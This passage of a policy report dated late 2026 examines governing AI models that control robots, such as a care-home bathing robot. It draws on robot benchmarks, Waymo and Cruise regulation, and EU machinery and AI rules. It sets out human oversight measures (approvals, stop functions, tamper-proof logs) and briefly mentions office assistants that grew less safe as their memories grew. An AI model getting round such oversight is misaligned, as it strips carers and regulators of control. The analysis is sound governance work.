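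Berman and colleagues got less favorable results with older models. They had general-purpose models supervise an action model called MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing its proposed movements. On the 40 kitchen tasks, which were familiar to MolmoAct, every supervisor made its performance worse. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, reduced performance more than two of its predecessors did because it overrode good movements too often. But the strongest supervisors added some successes on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never finish alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a similar problem. When Astra shares control with an action model, they can fail on tasks that the action model would have solved alone.

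A supervising model has to judge when not to override a competent action model, and current models aren't reliably good at this. Logs should therefore record what the action model proposed as well as what the robot did, so that an investigator can tell whether the supervisor missed a bad movement or interfered with a good one.

#### Time and money

Some of Astra's weakness with its hands disappears when it can keep trying. When *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gave Astra demonstrations of each RoboDojo task and up to ten times the normal number of steps, its success rate reached 81.9%. The extra steps alone roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra often detected a failed movement and tried something else.

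On eight real robot set-ups, the same researchers found it harder to achieve success by allowing more time. Motors have mechanical limits, some failed attempts are dangerous, and damage such as a broken cup can't be undone. A resident sitting undressed beside the bath also can't be expected to wait through repeated attempts.

By Playground's figures, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115, or roughly ten attempts at three minutes and $11.50 each. If progress continues for a year at the pace since September, Playground projects that the model would finish nine in ten, at about $12 per completed task. The saving comes entirely from fewer failures, since the projection doesn't assume cheaper computing. At the slower pace of the last two years, the model would finish about a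 quarter, at around $46 per completed task.

If a bath counted as one such task, an assumption that favors the robot, twenty baths a day would cost $2,300 now, $920 on the slower projection and $240 on the faster one. The faster projection extrapolates from less than three months, which is too short a period to support a care home's budget.

So one model can plan and control at the same time if the robot is stable, the job tolerates mistakes and someone will pay for it, but it can't yet do this for a robot that walks and touches people.

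### Memory, tools and a body together

A care robot also has to learn from one job to the next. The most direct test of the full combination is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), in which the evaluation firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. In October, the firm had previewed a test with physical robot arms.

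Each model got five practice episodes at each of ten household and light industrial tasks. It could keep notes, code and reusable skills, but the testers wiped everything else. The model was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, and began each one with a fresh copy of its saved files. It had to use tools, a body and a form of persistent memory in the same job.

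GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (57.5) and GPT-6.2 Sol (53.7). These scores include partial credit; GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 episodes. It got perfect scores for playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package.

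The models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A robot that can do sums on an abacus but can't load a washing machine seems poorly suited to care work, where handling laundry is much of the work.

The navigation result is a real advance. Earlier in the year, Berman and colleagues tested whether models could steer a real four-legged robot once round an office corridor using only its camera. Every model failed. Some steered the robot past a turning, and others continued as if it had turned when it hadn't. The simulated courses may have been easier than the office, but the advance matters because a care home can't use a robot that gets lost in a corridor.

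#### Does practice help?

Artificial Analysis measured all of its headline scores after practice, so they don't separate what a model learned in its five episodes from what it could already do. Other experiments compared the same model with and without some kind of experience.

| Test | Experience given to the model | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four humanoid tasks (SIMPLE) | Notes and code that Astra wrote after studying demonstrations | 70.8% | 90.8% |
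| 34 RoboDojo tasks | One demonstration, as images and positions | 22.9% | 17.9% |
| 34 RoboDojo tasks | One demonstration, as text | 22.9% | 12.9% |
| Four layouts of a block-and-box task (RoboColiseum) | The history of the current attempt | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The top row, from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, best shows what saved files can do. Before testing, Astra studied demonstrations of each task and chose what to save. Its files typically included written advice, example movements, pictures of good grips, small programs, and instructions for recovering from mistakes. The researchers then froze the files so that one test couldn't affect the next. Astra adapted the stored movements to what it saw instead of replaying them. In one task, it corrected for a surface that was four or five centimetres higher or lower than in the demonstration.

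Zhang and colleagues' results, in the two middle rows, show that an example can also do harm. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions from a demonstration in which the objects were somewhere else, but they didn't test this explanation. The results may differ from the top row because Astra had turned many demonstrations into advice for that row, but had only a single raw example for the middle rows.

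The history in the bottom row is short-term memory. Four layouts are very few, but without the history, Astra picked up the block both times and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it in the box.

Practice helps far less when the task changes. Berman and colleagues asked models to plan a whole walk from a map, without a camera they could use to correct mistakes. On a simple L-shaped corridor, Mythos Preview did well after a single practice example, and other models improved with more examples. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every time, even after twenty practice runs. The models seem to have learned a particular sequence of moves rather than how to plan a route. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* likewise found that what Astra learned from demonstrations transferred poorly to other tasks.

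That would limit what the care-home robot could learn from its own notes. A month of running baths in one bathroom might make it very good at running them there but help it little when a resident moves to a room with a different tub.

None of these experiments covers the situation that matters most for governance, in which a robot works for months and revises its own notes. The office assistants that became less safe as their memories grew had no bodies, and the humanoid that practised for five episodes had hardly any memory. Researchers have begun to study parts of this situation. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) mentions RoboICL, a system that gives Astra demonstrations and a persistent memory of its past interactions.

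*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also presents a prototype of a more realistic test. The model gets no demonstrations of the tasks, so it has to learn them while doing them, and the simulated world keeps moving while it processes each step. Astra sometimes acted on outdated observations of the room. It also failed to keep track of side effects, for example by leaving a refrigerator door open when it moved on to the next step, and it could leave a tap running in the same way.

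One system can therefore combine memory, tools and a body for short jobs in simulation and some jobs on real robots. Nobody has shown that the combination stays reliable over months of ordinary work.

### Specialists or generalists

Williams interviewed several roboticists after Astra's release, and they disagreed about how much a single model will be able to do. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, didn't expect Astra to take over everything, because it is too slow and doesn't react enough to sudden changes. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra was "not very useful" for now but had shocked people in the field.

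Huxiu's October article reports the investor Chen Zhe's rough estimate of opinion at IROS 2026, a leading robotics conference held in late September. By this estimate, about a third of attendees thought that language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose and specialist models each to keep their own role, and the rest thought general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. This is one investor's impression, reported second-hand, but it fits the interviews.

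Some people who sell robots are more excited. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October that he hadn't believed in AI enough, and that next year's GPT-7 might completely solve embodied AI. Unitree makes robot bodies, so he would benefit if someone else's model could run them all.

The recent trend favors the view that one model can do all of this. In Playground's index, the leading model's odds of beating a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Most of the jump came from general-purpose models, while specialist models have kept improving at the slower rate. Several objections to general-purpose models also concern things that tend to improve anyway, such as speed and price.

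Loss of connection is different, because a robot needs onboard software for when the wifi fails, however capable the remote model is. That software could be a smaller version of the same general-purpose model, in which case the two camps would disagree only about what to call it. For the next few years, the most likely arrangement is a large model that plans and handles slow movements, with small, fast software for balance, contact and emergencies. The largest group at the conference expected something close to this.

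Even with a division of labour, all the robots could use the same large model, with only the small software differing between them. The division therefore doesn't support treating each machine as a separate product with its own intelligence.

### One model in many machines

Astra has controlled single arms, pairs of arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Claude models have programmed a robot dog and flown a drone. A bathing robot in a care home, an arm in a hospital laboratory and a humanoid in a warehouse could all send their camera images to one supplier.

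Suppose this supplier's model is poor at recognising danger from heat. The bathing robot might scald someone, the laboratory arm might leave a hotplate on, and the warehouse humanoid might stack boxes against a heater. These would look to a product inspector like three unrelated accidents with machines from three makers. Recalling the bathing robot would leave the other two in use. Somebody would have to keep a list of which machines run which version of which model, and collect accident reports by model as well as by product.

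Updates create a similar problem. Huxiu reports that Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, said his team connected Astra to its existing robot software on the day the model came out, and that scores on all its benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra raised success about 25-fold with the same simulated arms and surrounding software. A care home might leave its kettles on the counter because its robot has never managed to lift one. After an update, the robot might lift one on the first try, even though no one at the home had changed the robot.

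An update can also make a machine worse at something without lowering its overall score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 performed about equally well across Berman and colleagues' eleven navigation tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher on the task of noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but its success rate at getting round obstacles it couldn't see fell from 15% to 3%. Residents leave glass doors half open and walking frames in odd places, so a care home might reasonably prefer the older model.

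A robot is worth retesting when its tools change, as well as when its model does. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the camera picture to measure distances, the same model's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. They conclude that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do as part of a robot. A certificate would have to cover both the model and the rest of the robot, because adding a tool or replacing the model can change what the robot can do.

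It makes more sense to approve a particular combination of model version, harness and body for particular jobs. When the supplier releases an update, the robot's maker could keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same tests on that body, then try the update on a few closely watched robots before sending it to the rest. But the old version may have a dangerous fault that the update fixes, and suppliers don't keep old models available for ever. For an urgent fix, the home could accept the new version at once and go back to having a nurse approve each bath until the tests are done.

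A shared model does have one clear advantage, which is that its supplier can correct a fault everywhere at once. If an accident in one care home reveals that the model misjudges heat, the correction can also reach every other home, laboratory and warehouse that uses it. Twenty homes with twenty different models would each have to discover such a fault separately.

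## Driverless cars, governed as products and as drivers

Thousands of driverless taxis already run on one company's driving software, so regulators have faced many of the problems that a care-home robot would bring. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives rides with nobody at the wheel (level 4 on the driving scale) in several American cities. Driverless cars have a longer record than any other autonomous machine that moves among the public. California passed a law in 2012 allowing tests with a safety driver, and has had rules for cars without one since 2018.

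Ordinary cars have always been subject to both tool governance and agent governance. In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates the vehicle by setting safety standards, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. The states regulate the driver through licences and traffic law. In a driverless car, the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so a single mistake can concern both NHTSA and the states.

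NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses, then sometimes moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A human driver who did that could get a ticket. Waymo treated it as a product defect and changed the software in every affected car.

### A company in the driver's place

Britain has decided in advance who takes over the driver's legal duties. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car needs government authorisation before it may drive itself, and a company must put it forward and become its "authorised self-driving entity". Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this can be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership between them. The entity remains responsible after the sale for the car continuing to pass the self-driving test.

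The test depends on safety principles that the government must write. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the requirement that these principles aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge careless driving against what a competent and careful driver would have done, so the Act uses a standard of conduct to decide whether a product may go on the road. This standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones.

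Each authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, in effect setting the scope of its authority. The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* lists a traffic infraction by the car among the possible grounds. Separate procedures cover urgent suspension and cases where the responsible company no longer exists. Care homes may one day need a procedure like the latter for robots whose manufacturers have closed.

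When a car is driving itself, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" if they could take control. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives. Without this protection, they could be prosecuted for how the software drove while they were legitimately not watching the road. They keep a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

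If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Using the car without a driver or licensed oversight is an offence. Injured people claim from insurers. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the government can order the responsible companies to put things right if they break the rules and road users suffer loss, damage or "annoyance".

Most of this is still a plan. Carrilho, writing in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for putting the Act fully into effect. The Act allocates duties carefully, but no British court has yet applied it to an accident involving a driverless taxi.

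### Whom to cite in California

California has more experience, and it changed its rules substantially in April 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. A company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

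Since July 2026, a police officer in California has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when an empty car breaks a traffic law, for example by making an illegal turn. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer can speak to the company's remote staff, then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV can ask for video and for data on speed, braking and steering. If the company can't correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

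The notice settles who is cited, but California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the accused company to report itself. The second weakness is more serious, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with thousands of cars, but the company could lose a permit after many notices if the DMV sees them all.

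The new rules also cover the people who supervise the cars. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A remote team large enough to help a few cars may be too small when the whole fleet needs help at once. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

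### Cruise and the paused video

California learned from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, how much it relied on companies' honesty. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to go that far, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

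The dragging was a product fault that engineers could work on by changing the software so that a car doesn't move off with someone under it. The alleged pause was a different sort of failure, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has reason to doubt its account of every other. An inspector can test a brake without the manufacturer's help, but usually needs the company's recordings to judge how a car behaved on a past trip. Honest reporting therefore has to be a condition of the permit, and it would help if police and regulators also had evidence that didn't pass through the company.

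### Waymo on the freeway

In 2026, a fault in how Waymo's cars handled freeways tested both kinds of governance. In April, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into active work lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

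Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 cars, its sixth recall according to Popa (2026), *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. It began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no outside owners to notify. No maker of ordinary cars could repair every vehicle that fast, because owners ignore letters and put off visits to the garage.

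But the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

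On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two federal recalls, one concerning closed lanes and the other concerning cars' failure to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

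| Response | Kind of governance | What it achieved | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| June recall | Tool | Put new software in every affected car within two weeks | Show that the cars would behave properly in the next closure |
| California's freeway ban | Agent | Removed the danger before anyone had a repair | Correct the software, or bind Waymo in other states |
| November recall for police hand signals | Tool | Corrected a known fault across the fleet | Decide whether Waymo should keep its permission to use freeways |
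| November recall for closed lanes | Tool, with an agent-style remedy | Put the fault on the federal record and kept driverless cars off freeways nationwide | Offer a permanent repair, which Waymo was still developing on 30 November |

The bottom row doesn't fit neatly into either column of the older system. A recall normally replaces or repairs something, but here the interim remedy was to restrict where the cars drive, much as a court might bar a motorist from driving at night. NHTSA's restriction stems from a defect and the DMV's from a permit, but for now they have the same practical effect.

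The ban's main advantage was that nobody had to find the cause first. A defect case needs an account of what is wrong with the product, and June's account was evidently incomplete. The DMV needed only to establish that cars kept driving into places where people were working. But a ban can't make a car better at recognising cones, and if Waymo never repairs the software, its taxis in California will continue to avoid freeways.

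The April rules also let the DMV respond proportionately. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either persuade Waymo to leave the freeways, as it had persuaded Cruise to shrink its fleet, or suspend a service that was carrying over a million passengers a month in the state. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the state has reduced the cars' autonomy in the one setting where they drove badly without reducing their capability.

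A 2021 California case is a precedent. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error shut down its driving system. NHTSA accepted the company's repair as sufficient, but the DMV, which had withdrawn the company's permit, gave it back only on condition that a safety driver sat in the car. The decisions were compatible because NHTSA was assessing whether the error was gone, while the DMV was assessing how much unsupervised driving the company had earned.

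### What 271 million miles can show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer over the whole distance. Waymo puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries at 95%.

These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the data behind them, and outside researchers have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared crashes in four cities in July. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). IIHS could make this comparison only because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless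 cars crash less often than people* notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. California's new rules require companies to report mileage.

The 82% is good evidence that the cars are safer on city streets. It has little bearing on the freeway ban, because the human figures in the comparison leave out freeways. Waymo also reports that none of the autumn incidents in closed lanes involved a collision, so a count of crashes would miss all eleven, even if the behavior behind them would eventually kill a road worker.

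Averages also obscure differences between types of crash on ordinary streets. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures compare the cars with all human drivers, so they don't directly show whether the cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard. Waymo says that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but difficult, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

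Still, the record strongly supports narrow restrictions over broad ones. If California had banned the cars from all roads and passengers had driven themselves instead, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's figures (3.77 − 0.67 = 3.1). A regulator who looks only at the video from Interstate 280 could easily make the roads more dangerous by imposing such a ban.

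### From the road to the care home

Driverless cars are the best existing model for governing a care-home robot, but they are an unusually easy case because they do only one job. The DMV could bar them from freeways because freeways have clear boundaries and the cars can still do plenty of useful work elsewhere. If a care home stops its robot from giving baths, the robot may still handle dangerously hot water when it makes tea. Limits on the robot would have to cover hazards as well as jobs, for example by keeping it away from anything above 40 degrees unless a member of staff is present.

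Accountability is also simpler on the road. Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so when a car enters a closed lane there is one company to hold responsible. In the care home, the robot's maker, the model developer, the writer of the harness and the home could all blame one another. A law modelled on Britain's authorised self-driving entity could keep a robot off the market until one company had accepted responsibility for how it behaves, including after updates. That company would need the contractual right to test a new model before the supplier switched it on, which a small robot maker might struggle to get from a large AI developer.

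The protection for the user-in-charge would carry over quite well. A night nurse who can press the stop button, but isn't controlling the robot, shouldn't be blamed for how it moves. She should still answer for her own duties, such as responding when it calls her. The home would also need a version of the licensed operator's duties, and San Francisco's power cut is a warning against understaffing them. If the wifi fails and twenty robots stop in different rooms, one nurse can't attend to them all.

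Waymo's cars operate on mapped public roads in areas the company chooses, and when one drives badly, police officers and other drivers see it and often film it. A care-home robot helping in a bathroom works in a space that changes whenever someone moves a stool, and where nobody should film without a very good reason. A regulator would learn about a near miss there only from the robot's log, the staff or the resident, who may have dementia. The Cruise case suggests that the maker shouldn't be able to edit that log.

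The comparison with people is the hardest part of driverless-car governance to reproduce for care robots. States have recorded human crashes and mileage for decades, so researchers can show that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. No comparable figures exist for how often human carers run a bath too hot or let someone slip. Care homes would have to count the baths their staff run and record the ones that go wrong before a regulator could hold a robot to the standard of a careful and competent carer.

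## Current rules for humanoid robots and software agents

Humanoid robots have no equivalent of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Legislators wrote most of the rules that apply to them with other machines in mind, and the newer rules for software agents mostly don't cover physical machines. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | What they cover | Status | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
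| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines in general, including most humanoids | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Tool, with some agent-style requirements |
| EU AI Act | AI in sensitive uses and in products, and general-purpose models | Partly in force; most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Both |
| China's ethics standard for humanoids | Robots that work closely with people | Proposed on 2 December 2026 | Both |
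| US ban on foreign-made humanoids | Robots from factories abroad | Reported in July 2026 | Neither |
| US AI AGENT Act | Software agents for consumers | A bill, not yet law | Agent |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | AI agents that plan and act over several steps | Published in January 2026, voluntary | Agent |

### Europe's rules for machines

The main European safety rules for humanoids are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers nearly everything with a motor and a moving part. One exception is household appliances for domestic use that fall under other electrical rules, so lawyers may eventually dispute whether the regulation covers a humanoid built for housework. It almost certainly covers a care-home robot, which is professional equipment.

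Most of these rules are tool governance. The maker must assess the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and design the machine to remove or reduce those risks. It then signs a declaration that the machine complies, adds the CE mark and keeps the technical file for ten years.

The new part concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy:

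- The risk assessment must cover hazards from the way the maker intends the behaviour to evolve, as far as anyone can foresee them at the time of sale.
- The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct it at all times.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and those data must last a year.
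- Where relevant, it must tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

Several of these requirements could appear in a new employee's contract. But the manufacturer must meet all of them through design before selling the robot, and no comparable requirements apply to whoever deploys it.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains its own model surely counts. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot with a frozen model and a growing file of notes, although its behaviour can change too. The sensible reading would include it, since the provisions exist to deal with behaviour that changes after the checks.

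### How the AI Act now fits in

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, or because it is part of a regulated product and affects safety. A humanoid could therefore fall under both the Act and the machinery rules. Perlo and colleagues called this overlap confusing and tangled in 2025.

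The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, deals with the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation by regulating high-risk AI in machines mainly under the Machinery Regulation. Only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply to these systems. In turn, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

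*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says that a maker should now need only one conformity assessment instead of two, and that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The European Union also postponed the high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. A humanoid that goes on sale when the Machinery Regulation takes effect could be on the market for about 18 months before any of the added AI requirements must apply.

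#### Who has to watch

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the maker of a high-risk system and the organisation using it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

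The Commission must extend the human oversight requirements in Article 14 to machinery. It does not have to do the same for Article 26, which no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. From December 2027, the Act will require a company that uses AI to sort job applications to put a competent person in charge of it, but will not require this of a care home that uses a robot to bathe people.

#### What the maker says it is for

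Much also depends on the intended purpose the provider declares. According to the Omnibus's introductory notes, AI has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. AI intended solely for assistance, automation or convenience does not have a safety function.

The legal definition of a safety component is wider, however, because it also includes a component whose failure endangers people. The model that plans a bath is meant to assist, but it can scald someone if it fails. The wider reading should apply because the definition is binding and the notes only help to interpret it. A maker still has good reason to argue for the narrower one.

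The maker's description can matter even more if it presents the robot as compensating for a disability. The robot may then be a medical device, and medical devices stay under the full AI Act. Care homes using similar robots could therefore have different duties if the makers describe the robots differently.

#### Where agents appear

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties that apply to a software agent depend on what people use it for. The Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to judge. Agentic AI shares the last code with other "emerging AI technologies". The products that go with these codes no longer include machinery, so a body could apply under the Act to assess agentic AI in a toy but not in a humanoid robot.

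### The missing standards

The Machinery Regulation sets goals, such as preventing hazardous situations, and leaves the numerical limits to technical standards. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed, its product is presumed to comply.

Those standards are not ready for humanoids. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a September guide that checked five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. The standard for industrial robots that balance actively had no publication date. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval, although Perlo and colleagues had described it as a 2025 edition.

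Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards are available, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Each maker must therefore justify its own limit on how hard a humanoid may press on an 88-year-old.

The applicable standard also depends on the robot's job. The same humanoid may fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot, so a buyer has to decide what the robot will do before checking whether it complies. This is difficult because the main appeal of humanoids is that they can do many jobs.

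### The care-home robot under EU rules

Suppose a care home in Dublin buys a robot in March 2027. A Chinese company built the body. An Irish firm wrote the harness and sells the complete robot under its own name. An American developer supplies the general-purpose model, which runs in a data centre.

#### The manufacturer

The Irish firm is the manufacturer, because it has the robot made and markets it under its own name. It must assess the risks of the whole machine, including what the model might do, and take responsibility for the result.

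If the Chinese company instead sold the robot under its own brand, it would be the manufacturer, and the importer would have to check its paperwork. If the home bought a bare body and had its own technician write the harness, the home might be the manufacturer, because the regulation also covers organisations that build machines for their own use.

This is the closest EU equivalent to Britain's authorised self-driving entity, since one company must sign a declaration for the whole robot. But the declaration concerns the robot's design. Although the company must act if it learns that the robot doesn't comply, it doesn't take on a carer's responsibilities as the British entity takes on a driver's.

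#### The model's developer

The American developer isn't the machine's manufacturer, and it probably isn't the maker of a safety component either. The Machinery Regulation uses that term for parts that a company sells separately to perform a safety function, if the machine could work without them or with ordinary parts instead. The developer sells its model for general use, and the robot would do nothing without the model.

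The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, requires the developer to give technical information to companies that build on its model. The Irish firm will want more, such as early access to updates.

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. That article also no longer applies to machinery and is not on the Commission's list, so the Irish firm will have to negotiate for access without relying on that requirement.

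#### Outside checks

The European Union requires an outside assessment for a few kinds of machine, including lifts for servicing vehicles. A humanoid robot that lifts people is not on the list, so it needs an outside assessment only if it has self-evolving, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. The assessment then covers only those systems.

An inspector might therefore examine the software that detects people near the robot, if that software counts as self-evolving. The Irish firm can do its own check of the planning model if the model has no safety function, so the model that decides how to run a frail woman's bath would get less independent scrutiny than a garage's car lift.

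#### The defined task

The firm must also define the robot's task. If the task is "fill the bath from the taps", the robot must be unable to fetch a kettle, but if it is "help residents to wash", fetching one is arguably part of the task. A narrow definition works like a written, legally binding scope of authority. The firm has a commercial reason to prefer a broad one, because it can't advertise the robot for jobs the definition leaves out.

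#### Changes after the sale

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of their work becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine, but someone who alters a robot for their own use at home does not. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and making the machine safe again requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

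| Change | Does the home become the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| The robot writes a note, "Prefers things done quickly" | No, because no person made the change. The maker should have prevented the robot from generating settings that could cause a hazard |
| The home switches off the nurse's approvals and the 40-degree limit | Probably not, because the cure is to switch them back on |
| The developer updates the model, as the Irish firm had planned | No. The firm remains responsible |
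| The home replaces the model with another company's | Possibly, if the new model creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices |
| The home connects the robot to a hoist | Possibly, because machines that someone arranges to work as a whole can count as one new machine |

These tests work well for a factory that fits a faster motor and then needs a bigger guard, but badly for the second row, where the home switches off the approvals. That may be the most dangerous change the home ever makes to the robot, but it requires no new guard, so it probably changes nobody's status.

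#### The supervisor

Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. That person can order the machine only to start, stop or move to a safe position. The function must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly. If the function is off, the machine must not run.

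In a bathroom, seeing the working area could mean a camera over the bath, though the word "indirectly" may leave room for something less intrusive, such as a depth sensor. The short list of orders also limits what a nurse can do if she notices the robot reaching for a kettle. She can stop the robot, but she can't use this function to forbid the kettle and let the bath continue. That would require an approval feature, which the regulation doesn't mandate.

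The regulation also does not limit how many robots one person may supervise or specify what training that person needs. It does direct makers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which is useful for night shifts. But even if the Irish firm supplied an excellent supervisory screen, the home could leave it unattended.

#### The records

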